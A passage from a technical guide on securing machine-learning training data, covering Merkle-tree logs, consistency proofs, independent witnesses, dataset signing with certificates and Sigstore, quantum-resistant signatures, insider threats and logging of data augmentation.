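new root = H(0x01 ‖ N0-3 ‖ H(0x01 ‖ N45 ‖ N67))

Both results must match. Because both calculations use N0-3 and N45, the operator cannot use one version of the old entries for the old root and another for the new root. Laurie and colleagues give a slightly longer example, from three entries to seven, which takes four hashes. In general, a consistency proof for a log of n entries has at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, where the brackets mean rounding up.

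The proofs stay short in very large datasets, because each doubling of the number of records adds only one level to the tree. A billion records make a tree of 30 levels, since log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9:

| Structure | To show that one record is included | To show that nothing old changed while the log grew from 900 million to 1 billion entries |
|---|---|---|
| Signed list | 32 GB | 32 GB, plus a saved copy of the old list |
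| Hash chain | 16 GB on average | 3.2 GB |
| Merkle tree | 30 hashes, 960 bytes | at most 31 hashes, 992 bytes |

Inclusion proofs are useful for checking a few records. They are unnecessary for a training job that reads every record, and a billion of these proofs would take up 960 gigabytes. The job can instead hash the records in order and compute the root directly. Laurie and colleagues give a method that combines each pair of hashes as soon as both are ready, so the program has to hold only about 30 hashes in memory at a time.

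### Rewriting is possible but detectable

A Merkle tree doesn't prevent anyone from changing old entries, even in a database described as append-only. Suppose a database administrator, or an intruder with the administrator's access, controls the data, the tree and the private signing key. This person can change the label in d5, recompute four hashes and sign the new root with any date. A reader who first sees the database after the change will find that the data, the tree and the signature all agree.

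A changed record can be detected only if someone other than the operator kept a signed root from before the change. An auditor who has one can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator cannot supply. The auditor then holds two roots that have valid signatures from the same key but cannot belong to the same log. This proves that someone with the key rewrote the history, but it does not identify them.

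A signed root takes up perhaps 150 bytes, so it is easy to keep. Its usefulness depends on where the company saves it and how often it saves a new one. If the company sends a root to its auditor every night, an intruder who breaks in at noon can still rewrite the entries made since midnight without leaving any trace in the tree. If it sends one a month, the intruder can rewrite up to a month of entries. The saved root also has to be out of the intruder's reach, so a copy in another folder on the same server doesn't help.

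The IETF's *CLL* (2026), an Internet draft on local logs and not a standard, makes the same distinction. A log that its producer keeps alone is tamper-evident only to people who already trust the producer. To remove the need for that trust, an outside party has to check each new root against the previous one. An organisation therefore cannot achieve by itself NSA's aim that no single entity should be able to manipulate the data undetected.

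### Two readers, two histories

Keeping old roots is not enough either if a dishonest operator maintains two versions of the log from the start. Suppose image 0417 is labeled "truck" in the version the operator shows the auditor and "car" in the version the training job reads. The operator adds to both versions every day and signs every root. The auditor's consistency proof between Monday's root and Tuesday's passes because both roots come from the same version, and the training job's checks pass for the same reason. The auditor and the training job can detect the difference only by comparing their roots.

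Laurie and colleagues warn that Certificate Transparency's own auditing does not stop this attack, and that readers therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They left the remedy to later work, and the usual remedy is now the witness.

A witness is an independent party that countersigns roots. The operator sends each new root to the witness with a consistency proof from the last root that witness signed. The witness signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Valsorda, who runs the open-source maintenance firm Geomys, writes in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that a witness needs to store only the latest root for each log. The article explains how to build a small log for a service that looks up people's public encryption keys.

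In the example, the witness signs Tuesday's root from the "truck" version. If the operator then presents Tuesday's root from the "car" version, it has no consistency proof, so the witness refuses to sign it. The training job accepts only roots with the witness's signature, so it rejects the "car" version.

The specification *tlog cosignature* defines the witness's signature as a statement that, at the stated time, the largest consistent version of the log that the witness had seen had this root. The witness cannot rule out a second version that the operator never showed it. A message on the mailing list of Sigsum (2022), a project that logs signatures, points out that the claim is also trivial for the first root, because the witness has nothing to compare it with. A team should therefore engage its witnesses when it signs its first manifest, because witnesses who start a year later cannot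 confirm that the log stayed consistent during that year.

### How many witnesses

Logs use several witnesses and require signatures from some of them, for example two of three. One honest witness would be enough if every reader required its signature, but readers cannot be certain which witnesses are honest, and they could not accept a new root while the only witness was offline.

How much protection this gives depends on simple counting. Suppose there are n witnesses and a root needs k signatures. To get two conflicting histories accepted, an operator needs 2k signatures, and honest witnesses will each sign for only one history. At least 2k − n witnesses must therefore have signed for both. If f witnesses are dishonest, the readers are safe as long as:

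2k − n > f

If readers require signatures from two of three witnesses, 2k − n is 1, so the operator needs only one accomplice to deceive them. The accomplice signs both histories, and each of the two honest witnesses signs the only one it has seen. Valsorda writes that readers are protected unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the log, which is too optimistic for this rule, because a quorum is two witnesses and one is enough. Requiring three of four would be better, since it withstands one dishonest witness and still works when any one of the four is offline.

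A low threshold such as three of ten gives no protection by itself, since two separate groups of three witnesses could each sign a different history without doing anything wrong. Valsorda's remedy is for the log's monitors to require signatures from at least eight of the ten. Eight plus three is more than ten, so at least one witness must have signed both what the monitor saw and what the reader saw. A later message on the Sigsum list describes the extreme case, in which the reader and the monitor trust entirely different witnesses. The operator can then show each of them a different tree without anyone noticing.

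Witnesses do not look at the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate. If an intruder adds a false correction that relabels image 0417 as "car", the log has still grown properly, so every witness will sign. Somebody who knows the data has to read the new entries. One easy way to do this would be to send each annotator a weekly list of the corrections entered under their name.

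Valsorda's article contains two more warnings that apply to training data. The first version of the monitoring code did not check how old a root was, so an operator could have hidden recent entries by presenting an old root with valid signatures. Anyone reading the log has to check the time on the witnesses' signatures. Also, an inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that it is the latest entry for that record. After an annotator corrects the label on image 0417, the old entry with the label "truck" still has a valid inclusion proof, so a training job that checks only this proof could use the wrong label. For now, the job has to read the whole log to find the latest entry for each record. Valsorda and colleagues are designing an index that would directly prove which entry is the latest, and they expect it to be ready for production before the end of 2026.

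### Finding witnesses

A company can have its log witnessed without publishing its data. The witness receives only the root, the number of entries and the hashes in the consistency proof. The proof can include leaf hashes. In Laurie and colleagues' example with three entries, two of the four hashes are leaf hashes. A witness who already has the image could compute the leaf hashes for "truck" and "car" and see which one matches. Adding a random value to each entry before hashing prevents such guessing.

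The public witnesses are still mostly experimental. The Witness Network, a volunteer project, keeps an open list of logs, and participating witnesses automatically add new logs from it. Valsorda used three of these witnesses, including one run by the VPN company Mullvad, and found that collecting signatures added less than a second to each new root. But Geomys runs one of the three, and its *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the witness has a fair chance of running into bugs and that no alarm wakes anyone when it fails. TrustFabric, a team at Google, offers several test witnesses and is still preparing one for production, according to Transparency.dev. The team has also given 15 small dedicated devices to custodians around the world. Because TrustFabric designed and operates all 15, they are not fully independent of one another, and Transparency.dev calls for more organisations to take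 part. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* makes the most definite commitment, which is to support its testing witness until December 2029.

An electricity company that trains one fault detector could have its outside auditor, an equipment supplier and a neighbouring utility each run the small program that checks and signs roots. It doesn't need a worldwide network, because having signers with no common interest in hiding a changed label matters more than having many of them.

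### Who could rewrite each store

NSA and its partners do not name a product. Many kinds of data store are said to keep a permanent history, and the most useful way to compare them is by who could rewrite that history undetected.

| Store | Who could rewrite history unnoticed | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary database with an audit table | Any administrator | Only a separate copy |
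| Write-once object storage | The storage provider, or anyone who can point the training job at different files | Hashes kept outside |
| Git and similar versioned stores | An administrator, if nobody has an earlier copy or version identifier | An earlier version identifier |
| Ledger database | The operator, if no earlier root has left the system | An earlier root |
| Transparency log with witnesses | The operator together with enough dishonest witnesses | Honest witnesses' signatures |
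| Private log with its root on a public blockchain | Nobody, for entries already under a published root | The published root |

An audit table is a second table in which the database records every change to the first. It helps catch honest mistakes, but an administrator can edit both tables, and the audit entries carry no hashes that an outsider could check.

Unlike everything else in the table, write-once storage prevents changes. The service blocks anyone from overwriting or deleting a file before a set date, and under the strictest settings even the customer's own administrators cannot override this. It usually still accepts a new version of the file, so a training job that loads the latest version may get an altered one. A Merkle tree can show that a record has changed but cannot restore the original, so it works well with write-once storage, which keeps the original.

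Git, the version-control system most programmers use, computes each version's identifier from its contents and the previous version's identifier. The history is therefore a hash chain, and anyone who wrote down last month's identifier can detect a rewrite. If nobody kept an earlier identifier, an administrator can replace the whole history undetected. The author and date of a version are whatever the person typed, unless the team also requires signatures. Teams with large files often add a tool such as DVC, which stores the data elsewhere and keeps only a hash of it in Git. DVC has long used MD5 for this, but anyone can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. MD5 is adequate for detecting disk errors, but an attacker who supplies a file could prepare a harmless version and a harmful one with the same hash and swap them later.

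### Products that closed and products that remain

Ledger databases seem closest to what the agencies describe. Users can work with them as ordinary databases, but they also keep a tree or chain of hashes covering every change. The best known was Amazon's Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB). AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown* lists it as closed since 31 July 2025, ten weeks after the agencies published their recommendation.

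For auditing, Amazon's cloud division suggested moving to Aurora PostgreSQL, as the AWS database blog explains. This is an ordinary database with good audit features. Vanhove (2024), in *Moving from Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) to ledger in Azure SQL*, objects that it offers no cryptographic verification, and DoltHub's *QLDB Deprecated. Looking for an Alternative Immutable Database?* (2024) objects that PostgreSQL is not immutable. Both have a commercial interest, since Vanhove works for Microsoft and recommends the ledger feature of its Azure SQL database, and DoltHub makes Dolt, one of the three open-source alternatives it names (the others are immudb and TerminusDB). But they are right about PostgreSQL, so a customer who followed Amazon's suggestion kept the history but could no longer prove that nobody had edited it.

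A dataset may have to remain verifiable after the vendor stops selling the product that holds it. A team that moves to a new log can record the old log's final signed root as the new log's first entry, and keep the old entries in a plain format from which anyone can recompute that root. Certificate Transparency has a similar rule that readers should know the final signed root of a log that closes, so that nobody can add entries afterwards without detection.

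Transparency logs, which are Merkle-tree logs designed for outsiders to check, are faring better. The Go checksum database is a good model for training data. It holds a hash of every published version of every module (a package of reusable code) for the Go programming language. Valsorda explains that Go's download command verifies an inclusion proof for each module, so programmers are protected without managing any keys. An attacker can still publish a malicious module, as Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) notes, but outsiders can detect any attempt to hide the entry or alter it later.

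For many years, Google's library for building such logs was Trillian, which needed its own servers and a database. Its successor, Tessera, is now generally available, according to Transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here*. Tessera stores the tree as "tiles", static files that each hold a block of hashes, so an ordinary web server or cache can deliver them. Valsorda's log is a directory on a disk, and the code for the log, the privacy protections and the witnesses is less than 500 lines in total.

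Other large operators have moved to tiles. Let's Encrypt, the non-profit certificate authority, runs its current logs on a tile-based program called Sunlight, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*. In *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025), it expects such logs to need far fewer resources than the first generation did. Some of the software is still immature. IPng Networks had to retire one of its logs because of a bug in TesseraCT, a certificate log server built on Tessera.

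A small team may prefer to put its root in a log that someone else runs. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, operates a public log called Rekor that accepts signed hashes of files. A team could submit the hash of its manifest to leave evidence outside its own systems. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announces a new tile-based version and explains that the project replaces its log from time to time and freezes the old one. The team therefore has to keep the inclusion proof it receives with the data. Built-in witnessing was not yet available when the new version was announced, but the announcement promised it "soon".

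### A root on a public blockchain

A public blockchain is a ledger that thousands of computers copy and extend by agreed rules. Storing a dataset there would be extremely expensive and would make the data public, but a root takes up only 32 bytes. Storing roots on the chain replaces the auditor who keeps old roots. It also makes it difficult for the operator to show two readers different histories, as long as both readers know in advance where on the chain to look. If the operator may publish anywhere on the chain, it can publish a different root for each history.

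Chen, Liu and Fayek built a system of this type, FG-Trac, and measured its overhead in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026). For each training example, FG-Trac records whether it was used for training or testing, when the model processed it, and how much it influenced the model's predictions for other examples. FG-Trac writes these events to an ordinary log, builds a Merkle tree over each batch, and publishes the root. Someone with permission to see the events for one person's data can retrieve those events with their inclusion proofs and check them against the chain.

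To estimate influence, the program uses a method called TracInCP. At several saved states of the model, it computes the gradient of the model's error on each of two examples, which is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to change that error. It then adds up the products of the two gradients:

I(s_j → s_i) = Σ_c ∇ℓ(θ_c, s_i) · ∇ℓ(θ_c, s_j)

where θ_c is the model's parameters at saved state c, and ℓ is the error on an example. A positive total means that training on example s_j helped the model with example s_i.

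Chen and colleagues ran the system on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and on two collections of brain scans, ABIDE and ADHD-200, with a more complicated model.

| Dataset | Examples | Time per pass through the data, without and with FG-Trac | Size of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 images | 9.31 s, 9.47 s | 1,199 MB |
| ABIDE | 871 people | 0.53 s, 1.31 s | 1,072 MB |
| ADHD-200 | 582 people | 0.28 s, 0.83 s | 479 MB |

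The models' accuracy hardly changed, nor did prediction time on the brain scans. Memory use rose by about 3% on the images and 8% on the scans. On CIFAR-10, training slowed by under 2%, less than the ordinary variation between passes. On the brain scans, training took 2.5 to 2.9 times as long, which Chen and colleagues attribute to writing the events and storing gradients for the influence scores. A team that only wants to protect its dataset needs neither, so these figures greatly overstate the overhead it would face. The tables do not include blockchain transaction fees.

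The log's size deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. Each published root has a fixed size, but the log behind it grows with every event. For CIFAR-10, the log is more than six times the size of the uncompressed images, which take up about 184 MB. The logs for the brain scans seem to grow with the square of the number of people, although Chen and colleagues write that they grow in proportion to the number of people and training events. ABIDE has 1.5 times as many people as ADHD-200, and its log is 2.24 times as large, almost exactly 1.5 squared. Both logs take about 1.41 kilobytes for every pair of people, probably because influence scores describe pairs of examples. Two datasets are not much to go on, but at that rate a study of 10,000 people would produce a log of about 141 gigabytes, compared with 320 kilobytes for the leaf hashes of a simple log of 10,000 records.

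Chen and colleagues recomputed the roots after every experiment, and all of them matched the published ones. This shows that the system raised no false alarms, but they do not report altering a log to see whether the check would fail. The system's ability to detect changes rests on the well-established mathematics of the tree. They also acknowledge that FG-Trac does not protect against an operator who suppresses events before publishing the root.

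## Signing the dataset and verifying its certificate

A witness can confirm that a log has only grown, but not who had the right to add to it. To check that, the team needs signatures, along with certificates that identify the signers.

A team could sign each record separately, but this is seldom worth the trouble. It is simpler to hash all the records and sign one short message that contains the root:

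m = name ‖ version ‖ number of entries ‖ time ‖ root

s = Sign(sk, m)

Here sk is the private key and s is the signature. If the message left out the dataset's name, an intruder could pass off another of the team's datasets, with its genuine signature, as the traffic photographs. The version number lets a training job reject an old copy. A small dataset doesn't need a tree, so the team can sign the hash of its manifest instead.

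The data manager signs the root, and the annotator who corrects the label on image 0417 signs that one entry, as NSA and its partners recommend. If only the data manager signed, the annotator could later deny having made the change. An annotator who corrects 200 labels in a day can sign a single list of them. The agencies' rule is written for people, but a script that crops a million images overnight needs its own identity. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of a tool for signing models, lists four platforms where an automated job can get one, including GitHub Actions and Google Cloud.

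The whole procedure for signing a new version is:

1. Each person who revised a record signs the new entry.
2. A program writes the manifest in a fixed order and encoding, so that every machine produces the same bytes, and computes the root.
3. The data manager compares the new version with the last signed one and reads through the differences.
4. The data manager signs the message m.
5. A timestamping service or a witness adds a dated signature.
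6. The team stores the signatures and certificates next to the data and keeps a second copy elsewhere.

Delay before signing gives an insider time to alter the data. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes the same risk for models between the end of training and publication. It recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. For a dataset, this means annotators should sign their labels as soon as they finish them, without waiting for the next release.

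### Six checks

Before the training job starts, an administrator installs a certificate authority's public key and a short policy listing who may sign which dataset. The job uses the authority's key to verify the data manager's certificate, then uses the key in that certificate to verify the signature on m. Large organisations often put an intermediate authority between the main authority and the data manager so that the main authority's key can stay offline. The job then verifies the intermediate authority's certificate as well.

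| Check | A failure it catches |
|---|---|
| The signature fits the message, and the data gives the root in the message | Someone changed "truck" to "car" after the data manager signed |
| The certificate leads back to an authority the job trusts | An intruder made a certificate in the data manager's name |
| The certificate was valid at the time of signing | Someone found an old key on a discarded laptop and used it after its certificate had expired |
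| The authority had not revoked the certificate by then | A data manager who left in June signed a new version in July |
| The policy allows this person to sign this dataset | The manager of the speech dataset, with a genuine certificate, signed the traffic dataset |
| The version is no older than the job expects | An intruder restored last year's signed copy |

The first check requires a program to verify the signature and recompute the root from the data. A carelessly written program may do only the first part, but the signature covers a message of perhaps a hundred bytes, so verifying it alone does not check any of the photographs. Recomputing the root takes nearly all the time. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) needed 800 seconds to hash a one-terabyte file on a machine with 128 virtual processors, while the rest of their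 verification took about six milliseconds.

Verification software can also be wrong. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0.1 of the model-signing tool fixed a bug in its command-line program. When a signature failed verification, the program also reported that it had passed and exited with the success code, so an automated pipeline would have gone on to train. A team can guard against this by changing one label in a copy of its dataset, confirming that the job rejects the copy, and repeating the test after every software update.

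Version 1.1.0 introduced an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. This is convenient for a model, where the extra file may be a note to users. For a dataset, the training job should load only the files listed in the manifest. If it loads every file in the folder, an intruder could add mislabelled photographs without touching a signed file.

### The time of signing

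Suppose the data manager's certificate runs from January to December 2026. She signs version 12 on 3 March and leaves the company on 30 June, and the authority revokes her certificate that day. Version 12 should still pass, since she had every right to sign it. Otherwise the team would have to sign its archive again whenever somebody left. The job should therefore accept a signature made at time t if:

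t_start ≤ t ≤ t_end and t < t_revoked

Unless the team arranges otherwise, the time t comes from the signer's own computer. If the data manager kept a copy of her key, she could in August set her clock back to March and sign an altered version 12. The job therefore needs the time from someone other than the signer. A timestamping service can provide it by signing the hash of her signature together with the current time. A witness can also provide it if it verifies her signature on the root before adding its own dated signature.

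If someone steals the key, t_revoked has to be the earliest time the thief could have had it, which may be weeks before anyone noticed. Every version signed in those weeks then fails verification, including legitimate ones, until the team has compared them with other copies and signed them again.

A revoked certificate looks the same as a valid one, so the job also has to fetch the authority's current list of revocations. Many programs continue if they can't reach the list, and an intruder on the network can exploit this by blocking the connection. The NSA and its partners give no rule for revocation.

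An outdated copy passes the first five checks because nothing about it is false. If the team removed some poisoned records in version 12, an intruder who restores version 11 brings them back under a genuine signature. The job has to store the highest version number it has accepted, somewhere the database's administrators can't write, and reject anything lower. An intruder could still hold back a new version so that the job keeps using the one it last accepted. The team can prevent this by setting a maximum age for the signed root, perhaps a week, and signing it again with a new date if the data hasn't changed.

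### Keys for years or for ten minutes

An organisation can run its own certificate authority and give the data manager a certificate that lasts a year or more. No information leaves its network, and the training job needs to trust only that authority. This is safer than trusting every public authority, as web browsers do. In 2011, intruders broke into one such authority, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued themselves false certificates for well-known websites. But somebody has to guard each long-lived key, replace it on time, and revoke its certificate when the owner leaves.

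Many people avoid this work when they can. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite surveys showing that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site, are signed with personal keys, though the site offers the option. The main public collection of Python software dropped a similar option because few people used it and many of the signatures were unverifiable.

Sigstore avoids most of the work by using each key only once:

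1. The data manager logs in with an account that Sigstore accepts, such as a Google or Microsoft account, and receives a token that confirms her identity.
2. Her computer generates a new pair of keys.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the new public key to her login name, typically for 10 minutes.
4. Her computer signs the hash of the manifest.
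5. It sends the hash, the signature and the certificate to Sigstore's public log, which returns an inclusion proof.
6. Her computer discards the private key.

The job later checks that the log recorded the signature within the certificate's 10-minute validity period. Revocation is almost unnecessary, because a key found the next day no longer has a valid certificate. Once the company closes a departed employee's account, that person can't sign anything new, but all their earlier signatures remain valid.

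The weak point is now the login, because someone who takes over the data manager's account can get a genuine certificate in her name. The log will record the extra signature, but someone has to check for it, so Sigstore advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity. Stolen logins are common enough to take seriously. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face accounts.

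Checking who may sign matters much more with the public Sigstore service than with a company's own certificate authority. The company's authority issues certificates only to people and machines the company knows, but Sigstore issues them to anyone with a suitable account, including the intruder. A valid certificate means very little until the job compares the name in it with the name it expects. The model-signing tool therefore requires the user to state the expected identity and the login provider. IBM signs its Granite models this way and publishes the address that users should expect.

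Sigstore's log also makes the signer's login name and the time of signing public, which an electricity company may not want. Red Hat's *Model Transparency* describes a version of the tool that can use a private Sigstore service. With a private service, the company runs its own log and needs outside witnesses for it. In Red Hat's example, the user downloads the first file of trusted keys from the same address those keys are meant to authenticate, so an intruder who controls that download controls every later check. Getting the first file by a separate route is safer.

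An organisation with an isolated network and its own certificate authority should probably use long-lived keys stored in hardware. Sigstore is the better choice for a team spread over several institutions with no common authority, and for any team that would otherwise leave its keys in a shared folder.

### A common format for signatures

If the signer and the training job use different software, they need a common signature format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signature goes into a separate file, which leaves the original files unchanged. That file contains the path and hash of every original file, one signature over the whole list, and the material needed to verify it. The signer can use an organisation's certificate authority,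 Sigstore, a bare key, or a self-signed certificate, although Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* notes that many organisations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates.

Signing the whole list of files once is safer than signing each file. If a team signs its image files and its label spreadsheet separately, an intruder could combine the images from version 12 with the spreadsheet from version 11. Every signature would be valid even if the labels no longer matched the images.

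The Coalition for Secure AI recommends the OpenSSF format and sets out a wider scheme of signed claims. The coalition is an industry group whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and it released the paper in November 2025, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). The paper describes three types of claim about models. Applied to a dataset, they would be:

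- Integrity: "This dataset has root R."
- Provenance: "I made this dataset from these sources by this process."
- Property: "This dataset has passed this test."

The person or organisation making a claim signs it. The user first decides whose claims to believe and then verifies the signature. If a claim turns out to be false, the user trusts that signer less. A supplier certification would be a property claim, and a signature on it would prevent the supplier from later denying that it made the claim. But the scheme depends on someone discovering that a claim is false, which may never happen with a web-scale dataset.

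The coalition suggests adopting signatures in three stages. An organisation first signs each item, then links each item's signature to the signatures of the items it came from, and finally adds structured claims that software can test against a policy. A team with an append-only log has already done much of the second stage for its dataset, because every new root covers the earlier entries.

### Datasets come second

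Both documents are mainly about models. Maruseac and colleagues include datasets among the files that one signature can cover, and since the tool signs any folder, a team could use it on its photographs today. The coalition mentions datasets in only one sentence, where it says that the same approaches can apply to them "once the software components are in place". Google described datasets as a future goal when it announced the tool's first stable version. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific software, proposed putting models and datasets into one manifest. Sharif's March 2026 proposal, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, begins with the origin of training data, but it is a single-author Internet draft that was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

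The known users of the format sign models. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* states that the company signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, another site for sharing models, has also integrated the format. Public examples of training datasets signed this way are hard to find.

The tool also has two limitations for datasets. It hashes files and parts of files, not records, so if one spreadsheet holds 10,000 labels, a change to the label for image 0417 shows up only as a change somewhere in the spreadsheet. The list of files can also get very long. At 100 bytes per line, a billion image files need a 100-gigabyte list. A team can avoid both problems by keeping its records in a Merkle tree and using the OpenSSF format to sign one small file that contains the root.

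Meiklejohn and colleagues propose something more ambitious for datasets. A developer would publish a short commitment to its training data and could later prove that a particular item was or was not in it, without revealing the other items. An ordinary log can't easily prove absence, because its entries are in order of arrival and a missing item could have been anywhere. The usual solution is to let each item determine its own place in a tree, so that an empty place shows that the item is absent. If that place were a plain hash, outsiders could test their guesses about the data. A verifiable random function prevents this:

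y = H₁(x)^sk

where x is the item, H₁ is a hash function that maps it to an element of a mathematical group, and sk is the developer's secret key. Only the developer can compute y, but it can prove to others that y is correct without revealing the key. A photographer could then ask whether a developer's committed data included her picture. The answer would apply only to the exact file she supplied, and it would not prove that the developer trained on the committed data and nothing else.

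### Quantum-resistant signatures

NSA and its partners ask organisations to adopt quantum-resistant signatures for training data. With today's common schemes, RSA and elliptic curves, anyone with a large quantum computer could calculate a private key from its public key and use it to sign anything. The agencies cite two standards that NIST, the American standards institute, published in 2024. One defines ML-DSA, whose security depends on hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and the other defines SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions.

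Hash functions are much less vulnerable to quantum attacks. The best known attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps to find another input with a given SHA-256 value, so a team can keep its Merkle tree and replace only the signature on the root.

| Scheme | Size of one signature | Signatures on a billion separate records |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (elliptic curve) | 64 bytes | 64 GB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 3.3 TB |
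| SLH-DSA, smallest version in the standard | 7,856 bytes | 7.9 TB |

Signature size matters only to a team that signs every record. One ML-DSA-65 signature on the root takes 3,309 bytes however large the dataset is. A million separately signed corrections would add only 3.3 gigabytes.

The available tools are a bigger obstacle. Version 1.1.1 of the model-signing tool, from October 2025, accepts hardware keys only for three elliptic curves, and Sigstore's default scheme also uses an elliptic curve. A team can work around this by signing the root twice, once with the tool and once with a separate ML-DSA program, and having the training job require both signatures. Requiring both also protects the team if someone finds a flaw in ML-DSA, which is much newer than elliptic-curve signatures.

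### Archive now, forge later

The argument for changing schemes early is weaker for signatures than for encrypted data, where it is strong because an attacker can record messages today and read them once a quantum computer exists. Archiving signed datasets now gives a later forger little advantage, because the forger needs only the public key, which was never secret. A forged signature also does no harm unless someone still accepts the old scheme, and a forgery made in 2040 cannot change the data that a model trained on in 2026.

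Data that people will still use in 2040 may be at risk from quantum computers. Suppose a company trains on the traffic photographs that year and relies on an Ed25519 signature from 2026. An attacker with a quantum computer could calculate the data manager's private key, change the labels, and sign the result with a date in 2026. If the witnesses and the timestamping service also used elliptic curves, the attacker could forge their signatures too, and the altered data would pass all six checks.

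The attacker still can't change a root R that somebody else wrote down in 2026. Finding altered data D′ with root(D′) = R would mean breaking the hash function. A root witnessed and dated before the old scheme broke therefore limits forgery, provided that the witness or an auditor kept a copy. The company in 2040 has to compare its data with that copy. Verifying the witness's old signature is no longer enough, since the attacker can forge it.

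A team can also sign its latest root with ML-DSA. Because the log is append-only, this one signature covers every earlier entry, including the annotators' old signatures on their corrections. The team has to add it before anyone can break the old scheme, and a government that could do so might not announce it. The signature takes a few kilobytes and some programming, so there is little reason to wait.

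### Stolen keys and dishonest insiders

Anyone with the data manager's key can sign a false version that passes every check until the authority revokes the certificate. If the key is in an ordinary file, an intruder can copy it and use it from anywhere. A hardware security module, or a cheaper USB token, generates the key internally and does not release it, so an intruder can sign only while controlling a computer connected to the device.

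The device does not prevent misuse during that time, because it signs whatever hash it receives. A token that needs a touch for every signature is harder to misuse remotely. A PIN helps only if a person types it in. The model-signing tool can read the PIN from a file, which allows automatic signing but also lets an intruder who can read the file use the PIN.

The Coalition for Secure AI cites the SolarWinds incident as an example of attackers using leaked signing keys, but this appears to be a mistake. In the usual account, the attackers inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' software during the build, and the company then signed the product with its own key as usual. Neither a hardware device nor a ten-minute certificate would have helped. The equivalent for a dataset is an intruder who changes the label spreadsheet an hour before the data manager signs it.

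Requiring two signatures can stop one person from changing the dataset without recording the change. The training job accepts a root only if two people on its list of approved signers have signed it. The second signer starts from a separately stored copy of the last version, applies the signed corrections, and computes the root on another machine. If someone has changed the label on image 0417 without entering a correction, the two roots will differ. The second signature adds much less protection if the signer approves the first signer's root without recomputing it.

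Requiring two signatures also makes a stolen key less useful. If an intruder has a 2% chance each year of getting a given signer's key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting both keys is 0.02², or 0.04%. Requiring two signers out of three, which lets work continue when one is on holiday, raises this to about 0.12%. The thefts may not be independent, though. If two signers keep their keys on the same server or log in through the same provider, one break-in may expose both.

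Insiders are harder to stop, because they have permission to make changes. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with a model's training. A dishonest annotator can sign a false correction, and both data signers will still compute the same root, so somebody has to look at the pictures. If the second signer examines a random share q of the corrections, the chance of seeing at least one of k false ones is:

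P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

A signer who checks a 5% sample has about a 91% chance of finding at least one of 48 false labels, assuming they recognise a false label on sight. If there is only one false label, the chance falls to 5%. The signature still preserves the annotator's name, so once someone finds one false correction, the team can review all of that annotator's other corrections.

The list of authorised signers needs protection too, because an administrator who can edit it alone could add two invented people and sign as both. The team can record the list in the log and require two existing signers to approve any change. The training job must then read the list from that log, not from a settings file that the administrator controls.

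## Recording augmentation, corrections and deletions

A signature shows who approved a new version of the dataset, and a consistency proof shows that the old entries are still there. To learn how a new record came from an old one, an auditor also needs an entry that describes the change.

The NSA and its partners ask for such an entry only when someone augments data "in a non-temporary fashion", a phrase they don't define. The phrase most naturally means that someone saves the altered file and a later training run can load it.

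### Augmentation in memory

Most image augmentation is temporary. The training program loads a photograph, flips or crops it at random, trains on this variant and then discards the variant. On the next pass through the data, it makes a different one. A run that makes 90 passes over 10,000 photographs trains on up to 900,000 variants, which would take up 180 gigabytes if stored at 200 kilobytes each. The agencies' rule doesn't require an entry for any of them.

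This leaves a gap, because an attacker who can edit the augmentation code doesn't have to touch the database. One added line could paste a small mark onto every truck while the stored photographs still pass every check. The team should therefore log enough to remake any variant: the version of the code, its parameters and the random seed. A seed is the number from which a program computes its "random" choices, so the same seed always gives the same choices. It helps to give every variant its own:

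s = H(run seed ‖ pass number ‖ record identifier)

x′ = A(x, θ, s)

where x is the stored photograph, A is the augmentation code, θ is its parameters and x′ is the variant. An auditor can then remake the variant of image 0417 from pass 37 without remaking the other 899,999. If all images share one stream of random numbers, the result for each image depends on how many numbers the program has already used, and often on how many parallel processes were loading data.

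*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a signed list of facts about a training run that covers most of this. The list includes the datasets' hashes, the rules for sampling from them, the exact versions of the scripts and libraries, and the type of processor. It records random seeds only as hashes, so an auditor who has only the list can't replay the run. Hashing also doesn't keep an ordinary 32-bit seed secret, because a computer can quickly try all 4.3 billion possibilities. It would be better to choose a 256-bit seed, log its hash before the run so that nobody can change the seed later, and log the seed itself afterwards.

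Even with all this information, exact reproduction sometimes fails:

- Two programs that decode the same JPEG file can give slightly different pixel values.
- A new version of a library may resize images by a slightly different method under the same name.
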